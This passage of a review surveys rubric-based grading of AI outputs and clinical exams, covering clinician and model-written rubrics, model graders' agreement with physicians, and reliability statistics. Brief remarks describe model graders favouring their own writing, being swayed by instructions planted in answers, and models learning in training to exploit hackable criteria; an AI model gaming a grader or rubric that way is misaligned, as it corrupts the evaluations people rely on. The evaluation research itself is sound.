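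Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 (53%) passed, and the researchers used 1,646 of those, two for each case. Nearly half failed to reliably pick out the note that their author had just chosen. Some clinicians may have struggled to put their judgment into words. They reported that treatment plans, the identity of the speaker and patients' emotions were especially hard to turn into criteria. Other rubrics may have failed because the notes were too similar or the scoring model made mistakes.

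Passing the test shows that a rubric captures one clinician's choice between two notes, but not that the other clinician would have made the same choice or that the rubric ranks notes of intermediate quality sensibly. The clinicians had also seen the notes before writing the rubrics, so they could tailor the criteria to the differences they had noticed.

Shah and colleagues then scored ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. When the model rescored a note with the same clinician's rubric, the median difference was zero and the average was 1.5 percentage points. Changing to the other clinician's rubric made far more difference. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, calculated as follows:

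tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ten notes form 45 pairs. Ignoring ties, if two rubrics put 31 pairs in the same order and 14 in the opposite order, tau is (31 − 14) ÷ 45, or 0.38. That was the median tau for the fifth version of Hyperscribe.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median score | Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Tau, clinician's and model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
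| 1 to 4 | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

Agreement in the later versions is about as low as among the business experts in *EuroExec*. But those experts gave their own verdicts on a shared checklist, while here one model gave all the verdicts and the disagreement came mainly from the rubrics.

The clinicians' rubrics stayed the same between the early and late versions, so the clinicians can't have become less consistent. Shah and colleagues attribute the fall in tau to ceiling compression. As the notes improved, their scores crowded together near the maximum, and at least a quarter of the notes from the last three versions scored 100%. When two notes differ by only a point or two, a single criterion or a little scoring noise can reverse their order. The earlier figures are therefore probably a better guide to how much the clinicians differed.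 Even in the early versions, two clinicians' rubrics put about a quarter of the pairs in opposite order.

The true difference between clinicians could be larger, because much of a typical rubric was fixed in advance. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating information already in the chart, and the median rubric had five criteria. Clinicians could also start from a ready-made draft.

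The last column of the table compares clinicians' rubrics with rubrics by OpenAI's o3 model. Shah and colleagues argue that ceiling compression can't fully explain the better agreement in later versions, and that the model's rubrics also improved. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, and that rubric didn't change between versions either. The notes did change, and perhaps o3's criteria happened to capture the remaining differences well.

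Four of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which developed Hyperscribe and paid for the clinicians' work. The company benefits if its product appears to improve and if rubrics that cost $0.02 can supplement ones that cost $29.50. Low agreement between clinicians also makes o3 look better by comparison. The team plans to release the cases and rubrics, which would let others check the result.

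### When models write the rubrics

The effect of rewriting a rubric is easier to isolate with a language model than with a clinician, because the model can start afresh each time, while the clinician will remember the first rubric. Gerek and colleagues, at the software company Faros AI, used this approach with rubrics for computer code. Their system reads a software project and a description of a fault, then writes about ten weighted yes/no criteria for a good repair. A second model grades each proposed repair.

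The researchers had the same model write three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, using the same instructions each time. They then scored four repairs per task five times with each rubric. The standard deviation of a repair's score was 0.020 when they only repeated the grading and 0.081 when they changed the rubric, about four times as large. The variance, which most reliability statistics use, was more than sixteen times as large. Tau was 0.96 between repeated gradings and between 0.73 and 0.75 across rubrics.

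The three sets of rubrics had almost the same average length, at 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria. They also did about equally well overall. On tasks with both successful and unsuccessful repairs, the chance that a successful one scored higher was 84%, 84% and 82%. But the results for individual repairs changed more than these averages show.

Three rubrics from one model are more like three rubrics one expert wrote on different days than rubrics by three experts. Chen and colleagues cite research in which rubrics were consistent within one model but differed considerably across models, so changing the author probably adds more variation.

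Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three models (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) grade two other models' answers to 100 writing tasks. Before grading, each evaluator recalled relevant knowledge about the subject, listed its likely biases and wrote its own rubric. The evaluators' scores correlated only weakly, averaging r = 0.22 for one model's answers and 0.25 for the other's. When all three had to use the headings "content", "style", "structure", "language" and "creativity" but still wrote their own criteria, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70.

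Song and colleagues conclude that much of the agreement reported between model graders is an illusion produced by the shared rubric. One of their examples is a pitch for a tutoring company in China, which banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. With an ordinary shared checklist, Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. When the models recalled the relevant policy and wrote their own rubrics, Claude gave it 6.5 and GPT gave it 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9.

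The example doesn't show that all agreement under a shared rubric is illusory. If one evaluator grades style and another grades content, we should expect low agreement, and common headings at least make them answer the same question. Each model in the experiment did its own grading, so the low correlations reflect both differences between rubrics and differences in how the models apply them. Gerek and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same grader throughout. Song and colleagues also had no human ratings to show which scores were more accurate.

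### Nine faults in a rubric

Some differences between rubrics reflect reasonable choices, while others come from mistakes. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) sort the mistakes into RIFT, a taxonomy with nine categories in its latest version. They developed it over four rounds in which experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The examples below are based on theirs.

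| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | 10 points for correct totals on 30 invoices, with no answer key |
| Non-atomic criterion | One 10-point item for being clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
| Missing criterion | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
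| Rigid criterion | The answer must use one particular programming library when others would do |
| Redundant criteria | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |
| Hackable criterion | Points for listing ten advantages and ten disadvantages, relevant or not |
| Misaligned criterion | Points for academic citations in a haiku about winter |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for a memo's filename and 1 for its main recommendation |

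Aich and colleagues class subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic criteria as threats to reliability because they make graders disagree. The other six threaten validity, and graders can agree perfectly despite them. For example, graders would all agree that a haiku fails a criterion requiring citations, even though a haiku doesn't need them. In the memo example, the full rubric also gives 5 points each for a statistic and clear headings, so a memo that gets the central recommendation wrong can still earn 15 of 16 points, or 94%.

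Experts sometimes weight criteria badly too. Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics from two collections of professional and computing tasks and asked a panel of five judges whether each criterion was essential. They could compare the panel's judgments with the weights in 48 of the rubrics, and in 10 of those, the less essential criteria tended to earn more points.

The judges that the paper's abstract calls an expert panel were personas played by GPT-5.5. In the 10 rubrics, the experts' weights therefore conflict with a model's opinion, which may sometimes be wrong. Chance could also produce some of the reversals, because the average correlation between weights and panel votes was only 0.195.

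A criterion can also affect scores by being easy to meet, so a rubric writer who picks easier criteria will give every model a higher score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a statistical model predicted a model grader's verdicts better than chance using only the wording of the criteria, not the answers. The paper suggests that ambiguous wording may be the cause, but easy criteria would have the same effect. The physicians' verdicts in HealthBench also varied with the criterion.

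### What experts add

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares expert-written with model-written rubrics, using 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. It favours difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote short lists of yes/no criteria from the instruction, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept the points they agreed on. Models then had to pick the better answer in each pair.

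| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models in this comparison were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Their own rubrics still raised overall accuracy for every model, though Chen and colleagues warn that a model-written rubric can do more harm than having none. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% as the researchers gave it more rubrics to draw on, but it reached 75% with two human criteria and 85% with eight. The errors that remained with human rubrics came partly from ambiguous preferences and partly from mistakes by the model grader.

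In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric rewards saying that this is unrealistic and covering a clearly defined subset. The model-written rubric rewards particular programming tools and complete coverage, so it favours an answer with a false claim to handle every query. In another case, a user asks how much 120,000 will earn in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model-written one rewards a calculation based on an invented rate.

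The size of the gap depends partly on the test, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs that mislead models. The models that have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro may also write better rubrics. Zhang and colleagues also report that 54% to 76% of the criteria from five automatic methods, which they call hallucinations, matched nothing in the human rubrics. But a second expert's list would also contain criteria missing from the first. Because the reviewer merged the two annotators' lists, the results don't show how much of the mismatch is ordinary variation between experts.

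*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) includes a HealthBench example that shows the difference in medical knowledge more directly. A woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if complications arise. The physician-written rubric includes specific advice on a prolapsed umbilical cord and deducts points for manoeuvres she can't perform on herself. A small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote more general criteria about warning signs and urgent transfer.

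The small model also mistakenly gave negative weights to good behaviour, such as −4 for a reply that "does not downplay the urgency". A reply that met all ten criteria in that rubric would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. If the mistake was common, it would help explain why physician-written replies to 300 HealthBench questions averaged −0.035 with this model's rubrics but 0.366 with the original ones.

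The physicians' rubric also has faults. It gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour, but takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Five of its 14 criteria concern getting help or reaching a better-equipped facility, so a reply that omits this advice can lose credit several times.

More elaborate methods produce better rubrics. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write five drafts and choose the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. The model then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. The resulting scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's scores did. However, the procedure deletes a criterion if the weaker model meets it clearly more often than the stronger model does. It may therefore delete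 a criterion for something important, such as admitting uncertainty, if the stronger model is worse at it.

Human examples can help correct a model's preferences. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's initial rubrics favoured model-written text over expert writing. Later rubrics preferred the expert writing, but only after another model had revised the instructions for writing rubrics four times, using examples where the rubrics had failed to do so.

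Model-written rubrics look better in the Hyperscribe results than in those from RubricBench, but the tasks were different. A note should reflect what happened in the consultation, and o3 was given the transcript. In many RubricBench tasks, the rubric's author has to notice something that the user left out. Shah and colleagues also didn't apply their acceptance rule to o3's rubrics, which would have shown whether those rubrics gave higher scores to the notes that clinicians had chosen. Two rubrics can agree fairly well on a ranking even if both miss an important error.

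Experts also know conventions that a task description may not mention. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) reports that replacing human rubrics with model-written ones often made automatic scoring of short answers worse, possibly because the model didn't know what the examiners expected. Even rewriting an expert's criteria can lose information. When a model expanded the criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between human and model graders fell by 15% to 20%. Short expert-written criteria with a concrete example of what counts worked better.

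## Can a language model replace the expert grader?

Grading with a rubric often takes thousands of verdicts. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for all 41,180 verdicts they needed to grade Google's health summaries. At one minute each, a physician would have needed nearly 700 hours. Whether a model is a good substitute for an expert depends partly on how developers prompt it, and the evidence for it depends on whose verdicts they compare with the model's.

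### One criterion or the whole rubric per prompt

HealthBench sends its grader one criterion at a time, as does *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics. *Autorubric*'s grader returns a verdict with a reason of one or two sentences, and can also answer that it cannot assess the criterion. Separate requests should reduce halo effects. Putting the whole rubric in one prompt is usually cheaper, because the grader processes the reply being graded only once.

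Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared the two approaches for RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. They measured error as the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. In one test, five models graded 48 biology answers that three biologists with doctorates had already graded. The models used lists of 1 to 22 yes/no items.

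| Grader | Error, whole rubric at once | Error, one item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

The three smaller models did better when given one rubric item at a time, and the two larger ones did slightly better with the whole rubric. The differences are well within the margin of error for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a second test, experts had rated on a scale from 0 to 6 how far AI agents got with ordering DNA. All five models came closer to the experts' ratings with the whole rubric. Dev and colleagues recommend the whole-rubric prompt as the default.

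That advice may not apply to HealthBench, because the RAND study compared total scores. If a grader wrongly credits one item and wrongly rejects another, the mistakes cancel and the total is still right. In HealthBench the two items could have weights of +10 and +3, so the total would be wrong.

The study's main result is an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of "baseline" graders. The baseline graders were weaker models that received the whole rubric too, so the improvement came from using a better model and is also little evidence about the effect of prompts.

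Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with nonexperts. On the biology answers, three research assistants with little training in biology had an average error of 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points and not statistically significant. On school essays, GPT-4.1 was about 3 points closer to the experts than three administrative assistants were. GPT-4.1 graded the biology answers in 16 seconds for $0.16, while each research assistant took four hours and cost $240. These results support replacing nonexpert graders with a model. Justifying the replacement of an expert would also require knowing how much a single expert typically differs from the experts' average.

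### How closely GPT-4.1 matches physicians

To validate a medical grader, developers have physicians judge a sample of replies and compare the two sets of verdicts. The usual measure is macro-F1. It starts with a separate F1 score for each verdict, which for "met" is

F1(met) = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of times both the grader and the physician gave a verdict of "met". FP is the number of times only the grader did, and FN is the number of times only the physician did. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1(met) and F1(not met), so both verdicts count equally even if one is rare.

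On HealthBench, a grader that marked every criterion "met" would agree with 77% of the physicians' verdicts, about as often as two physicians agree with each other. But its F1 for "not met" would be zero, and its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

HealthBench reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as a grader. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 cases with 6,200 physician verdicts and got 0.707. Both figures compare the grader with each physician separately, so when two physicians disagree about a reply, the grader has to contradict one of them.

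The disagreement rate that Borgohain and Mariathas report lets us estimate how other graders would do on this test. If two physicians judge every reply, they both say "met" in about 66% of cases, both say "not met" in 12%, and disagree in 22.5%. The values below are rough calculations from those proportions, except for the GPT-4.1 figure.

| Grader | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 0.44 |
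| Says "met" at random 77% of the time | 0.50 |
| Another physician | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 |
| Matches the physicians whenever they agree with each other | 0.80–0.86 |

GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a HealthBench physician about as well as a second physician would. But a grader that matched every unanimous verdict would score at least 0.80, however it graded the disputed cases. GPT-4.1 scored lower, so it must contradict the physicians on a fair number of replies where they agree with each other.

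The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria, which made up 15% of the criteria Agnoli and colleagues used. It doesn't show how accurately GPT-4.1 applies criteria written for a single conversation.

### Matching physicians and being right

Other medical benchmarks also use agreement between physicians as the standard for a model grader. *LiveMedBench* (2026) had two physicians and the grader judge 50 cases, and used the macro-F1 between the physicians as the baseline. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians judge 159 answers, and used their majority verdict as the reference. The grader passed if its macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' own values, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample, which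 produces a wider interval.

A grader that passes such a test can still make many mistakes. Suppose that every criterion has a correct verdict, and that each physician finds it 87% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two physicians would then agree on

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77%

of verdicts, which is about the rate in HealthBench. A model that agreed with them equally often, and whose mistakes were also independent, would be right about 87% of the time too. On a typical HealthBench rubric of 11 criteria, it would get one or two verdicts wrong per reply.

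If the model's mistakes aren't independent of the physicians', agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy. A model that shared the physicians' habits, such as overlooking a dosing error in a confident reply, would agree with them more often without being right more often. When a criterion is so vague that physicians interpret it differently, there may be no correct verdict.

Equal accuracy would also not make the model and the physicians interchangeable, because the leniency or strictness of a single grader doesn't average out.

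### Disagreement between model graders

If model graders are mostly accurate, different models should usually reach the same verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on reports by three AI research systems, which search the literature and write long answers. Experienced AI researchers wrote the rubrics, which contained 931 yes/no criteria for 65 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53.

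Kappa was 0.48 for optional details (weight 1), 0.57 for supporting points (weight 2) and 0.53 for core findings (weight 3). It varied more between the systems that wrote the reports than between these weights.

| System | Same verdict | Kappa, all criteria | Kappa, core findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 82.9% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 77.2% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 75.4% | 0.40 | 0.31 |

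Both graders gave Gemini's system the highest average score, but they agreed least about its reports. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the best system is the hardest to evaluate consistently. Part of the drop in agreement comes from kappa's correction for chance, because a strong system meets most criteria and graders would often agree by chance. On core findings, the graders gave Gemini's system the same verdict 77.2% of the time, slightly more often than on its criteria overall, but kappa was lower. The correction doesn't explain the whole drop, because the percentage of matching verdicts also fell from Grok's system to Gemini's.

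Agreement was even lower in Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, where GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet graded research plans. For every rubric item, the grader listed which of seven general guidelines the plan violated, for example by being vague or overlooking a flaw. The item counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.37 to 0.42.

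The graders agreed much more on whether a plan covered everything in the item (0.57 to 0.63) than on whether it overlooked flaws or justified its choices (0.20 to 0.35). They were much more consistent at noticing that something was present than at judging its quality.

### Leniency, wording, order and self-preference

In three quarters of the 600 cases where Claude and Gemini differed over the research reports, Gemini marked the criterion "met" and Claude marked it "not met". As a result, OpenAI's system averaged 0.77 with Gemini as the grader and 0.62 with Claude. No human expert judged the disputed criteria, so the results don't show which model was more accurate.

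A grader's strictness also depends on the prompt. Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own computers were often too lenient. Asking the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before judging the rubric items made it stricter and brought its verdicts closer to Claude's.

One form of leniency is to give credit for something that an answer only implies or partly explains. Rao and Callison-Burch report a possible example from a test on college students' chemistry answers. After seeing five graded examples, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdicts 81% of the time overall, but it matched only 5 of 32 on the criterion that an answer "partially explains" the relationship between two kinds of energy. They attribute this to the model's tendency to credit partial explanations that the human grader rejected.

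Another likely cause is that the toolkit has the model judge each criterion in a separate request. The same rubric had a criterion for a full explanation, worth twice as much as "partially explains". The highest score any student received equals the total for all the criteria except "partially explains", so the human graders probably treated the two as alternatives. The model didn't have this information. A full explanation is at least a partial one, so "met" would be a reasonable verdict on "partially explains" as written.

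Small changes to a rubric can matter too. Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite their rubrics to make them clearer, with explicit rules and examples. For school essays, GPT-4.1's error hardly changed, from 0.134 to 0.131. But in a test of how far chatbots had complied with harmful requests, its error rose from 0.098 to 0.436. Three other graders had almost exactly the same error with the rewritten rubric, which suggests that the rubric led them all to give nearly every reply the same score. A developer who read the new rubric without checking the resulting grades against expert scores might have thought it was an improvement.

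In a less extreme comparison, Hisada and colleagues adapted translated HealthBench criteria to Japanese medicine. 17.7% of the verdicts on the modified criteria changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader simply judged again. Many of the edits deliberately changed what a criterion required, such as which emergency number to call, so only part of the difference can reflect sensitivity to wording.

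The order of the options can influence a grader choosing from a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch normally shuffle the options, but they also tested graders without shuffling on 80 chatbot conversations. Agreement with the reference labels fell by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 4.6 points for the much weaker LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The choice of grader mattered far more, since the three models matched 60%, 51% and 19% of the labels.

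Models may also favour their own writing. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found this bias. The bias is a particular concern for HealthBench because OpenAI made both the grader and many of the models that developers test on the benchmark. A single macro-F1 for all replies can't show whether the grader's mistakes favour one company.

The newer studies offer only indirect evidence on this bias. Goel and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, which also wrote the highest-scoring plans, as one of three graders. The pattern of results stayed the same when they left out its verdicts. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Gemini 3 Flash scored Gemini's research system 0.12 higher than Claude did, but it scored OpenAI's system 0.15 higher. We would expect the opposite if it favoured Google's products, although Gemini's system had less room to gain because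 its scores were already high. Neither comparison rules out a small preference.

Text in an answer, such as instructions on how to score it, can also sway a grader. A model may learn during training to exploit any of these weaknesses.

### Language models as OSCE examiners

In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) tested model graders on the clinical exam itself. They gave four models the transcripts of ten OSCE interviews, and the models scored the students on a 28-item communication scale, rating each item from 1 to 5. Experts had agreed on 174 scores for the same interviews.

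The models matched the experts' scores exactly 27% to 44% of the time and came within one point 67% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. Coming within one point is a lenient test, because an examiner who gave every student a 3 would pass it whenever the expert's score was from 2 to 4. Choosing the best prompt for each item raised exact agreement to as much as 52%, but the researchers chose those prompts using the same ten interviews on which they measured agreement, so agreement would probably be lower on new interviews.

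The models were more useful for separating scores of 1 or 2 from scores of 3 or more, which they did correctly 75% to 88% of the time. Geathers and colleagues conclude that models shouldn't replace examiners but could help identify students who need support. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old, and newer ones might do better.

A narrower task produced much better agreement. Geathers and colleagues cite a study of 2,027 recorded exams in which GPT-4 judged only whether the student had summarised the patient's medical history. Its kappa with human graders was 0.88. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a single concrete action is probably easier to recognise in a transcript than five levels of skill. If so, the yes/no criteria in AI rubrics suit model graders better than the rating scales in many clinical exams do. This advantage would shrink for criteria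 that require judging quality, as it did for the research plans.

### Stable scores and shared bias

In the OSCE study, Geathers and colleagues had GPT-4o score the interviews five times, and its scores were highly consistent (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.98). Repeated answers should be almost identical because they set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it nearly always choose the most probable next word. However, it often disagreed with the experts.

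A simple equation shows why the two findings are compatible. Each score consists of three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

When the same grader scores an answer twice, the quality and the bias are the same both times, so the scores differ only because of noise. A grader that adds 20 points to every long answer will add them each time, and its scores will still look reliable.

Averaging repeated scores has the same limit. Rao and Callison-Burch took the majority verdict of three or five runs of Gemini 3 Flash, which increased its agreement with the reference labels by at most 1.1 percentage points.

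Siro and colleagues found a similar contrast between consistency and accuracy with five models. Using rubrics it had written itself to grade summaries of biomedical papers, GPT-4o gave the same score 92% of the time whether or not its prompt contained graded examples. But the models' scores for these summaries correlated with human scores at less than 0.3 when the models applied human-written rubrics. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the rubrics differed. For conversations, where the criteria depended less on specialist knowledge, the correlations were about 0.8 to 0.9.

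Using several models can reveal a bias that only one of them has, but not one they all share. The four models in the OSCE study all had trouble with some of the same items, including whether the student avoided jargon and reached a shared plan with the patient. A panel of these models could therefore agree on the wrong score.

The research plans are a clearer case because Goel and colleagues also had machine learning experts judge the rubric items for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. Kappa between each model and the expert majority was 0.10 to 0.25, lower than the 0.37 to 0.42 between models, although the between-model figures come from a wider set of plans. The models agreed with the experts on 89% to 98% of the items the experts considered unsatisfied, but on only 22% to 49% of the items they considered satisfied.

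So all three models were much stricter than the experts, and comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed this. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the models checked for violations of the guidelines. Whether the models were too strict or the experts too lenient depends on what the rubric is meant to require, as in the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers.

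## How many tasks, graders and rubrics does a dependable score need?

Standard checklists made OSCE examiners more consistent, but Newble reports that later research found case specificity to be a much larger source of unreliable scores. A student who takes an excellent history from a patient with chest pain may do badly with a patient who has a headache, or even with a similar case. The result of a short exam therefore depends heavily on which cases it includes.

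### Why exam designers added stations

Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, analyzed the scores of 278 students in Mexico City, who each completed 18 six-minute stations. Differences in students' overall level accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in station scores. Another 51% came from students doing better or worse at a particular station than their overall level and the station's difficulty would predict. That share also includes random error and inconsistent marking, because only one examiner scored each performance.

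Averaging over n stations divides the 51% by n but leaves the 4.8% unchanged, so the reliability of the average is

4.8 ÷ (4.8 + 51 ÷ n)

This gives a coefficient of 0.09 for one station, 0.48 for 10 and 0.63 for 18. Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take 43 stations, or more than four hours. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.93 for their exam, but the standard formula doesn't produce that figure from their variance components.

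Newble also concludes that an OSCE on its own would need to last four to eight hours. In one exam Newble describes, a 90-minute OSCE had a reliability of about 0.6, and the school reached 0.8 by combining it with a 90-minute written test.

Most exams fall short of the target. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 estimates from 39 studies and found an average reliability of 0.66 across stations. Scores were more reliable in exams with more stations or more examiners per station. The average across items within a station was higher, at 0.78, but this shows only that students who do well on one part of a case tend to do well on the rest of it. The number of stations doesn't fully explain reliability. *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors* reports a reliability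 of 0.82, standardised to ten stations, for a general medicine exam.

An exam with a limited number of examiners can run more stations or put more examiners at each one. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, provide data for comparing the two. They filmed 12 veterinary students at four stations, and six experienced and six novice examiners each scored every film. They then projected the reliability of the checklist scores for longer exams.

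| Stations | One experienced examiner | Two experienced examiners | One novice | Two novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Two examiners at four stations make as many judgments as one examiner at eight. The two designs have almost the same projected reliability with experienced examiners (0.64 and 0.63), but with novices the eight-station exam has the higher projected reliability (0.44 versus 0.35).

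These projections assume that the same examiners mark a student at every station. In most OSCEs each station has its own examiner, so an extra station adds a new case and a new examiner. With different examiners at each station, the same variance components give experienced examiners 0.67 for two examiners at each of four stations and 0.72 for one at each of eight. Adding stations is therefore usually the better use of examiners. In an AI benchmark, an extra task adds a new case but usually keeps the same grader, so this advice doesn't carry over directly.

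### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats every score as a sample. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that developers want to know how a model would do across all the tasks and graders they might have used, and rarely care how it does with the particular ones they chose.

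In a G-study, several graders score several models' answers to the same tasks, and a statistician splits the variance in the scores into components. In a D-study, the statistician then uses those components to predict how reliable other combinations of tasks and graders would be. The table below gives the components that matter for comparing models, with invented values for scores out of 100.

| Component | Source | Value |
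|---|---|---|
| V(model) | Real differences between models, averaged over all tasks and graders | 4 |
| V(model × task) | Models doing better or worse on particular tasks than their average predicts | 100 |
| V(model × grader) | Graders favouring or penalising particular models | 2 |
| V(residual) | Everything else, including luck in a single answer or verdict | 60 |

V(model × task) is the equivalent of case specificity. For T tasks and G graders, where every grader marks every answer, the reliability coefficient is

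V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × grader)/G + V(residual)/(T × G)]

The formula omits task difficulty and graders' general strictness. If all models have the same tasks and graders, a hard task or a strict grader lowers every model's score equally, so the comparison doesn't change. Strictness would matter if a developer had to show that a model scored above a fixed threshold, such as 60%.

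With 50 tasks and one grader, the coefficient is 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 2 + 1.2), or 0.43. The next table compares this with three larger designs.

| Tasks | Graders | Error from tasks | Error from graders | Residual error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

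Using ten times as many tasks nearly eliminates the error from tasks, but the error from graders stays at 2. With a single grader, the coefficient cannot exceed 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.67, no matter how many tasks there are, because adding tasks doesn't remove any bias the grader has for or against a particular model.

The same applies to a rubric author whose criteria favour some models. Suppose V(model × author) is also 2. If one physician wrote all 500 rubrics, the coefficient for the largest design would fall from 0.82 to 0.58. If 50 physicians wrote ten rubrics each, it would be 0.81, because most of their individual preferences would cancel out. Two clinicians' rubrics can therefore rank the answers to one case very differently and yet have little effect on an average over hundreds of cases. HealthBench also has many rubric authors, so mainly the preferences they share remain in its scores.

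### Estimates for language models

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated these components from about 350,000 verdicts. Nine model graders scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on a general scale from 0 to 5. The tasks came from three public collections of chatbot questions and a fourth set of tasks that Anand had selected because models' scores on them differed widely.

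Language models also clearly showed case specificity, so a model's result on one question is a poor guide to its result on the next. On MT-Bench, one of the public collections, the variance from systems doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular questions was 0.286, compared with 0.044 for general differences between systems.

Anand also calculated the highest coefficient a single grader could reach with unlimited tasks, and how many graders would be needed to reach 0.8 with 30 tasks.

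| Tasks | Limit, six current graders | Graders needed | Limit, all nine graders | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's selection | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

The panel of nine includes an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, so the figures for the six current graders are more relevant to a developer today. A single current grader is enough for two of the four sets.

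Scoring instructions mattered as much as the choice of graders. When Anand replaced the general scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, which include reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3. Expert-written criteria might also help, since they too specify what to look for, but the main experiment didn't include any. In a pilot, a checklist separated the models about a quarter as well as the general scale.

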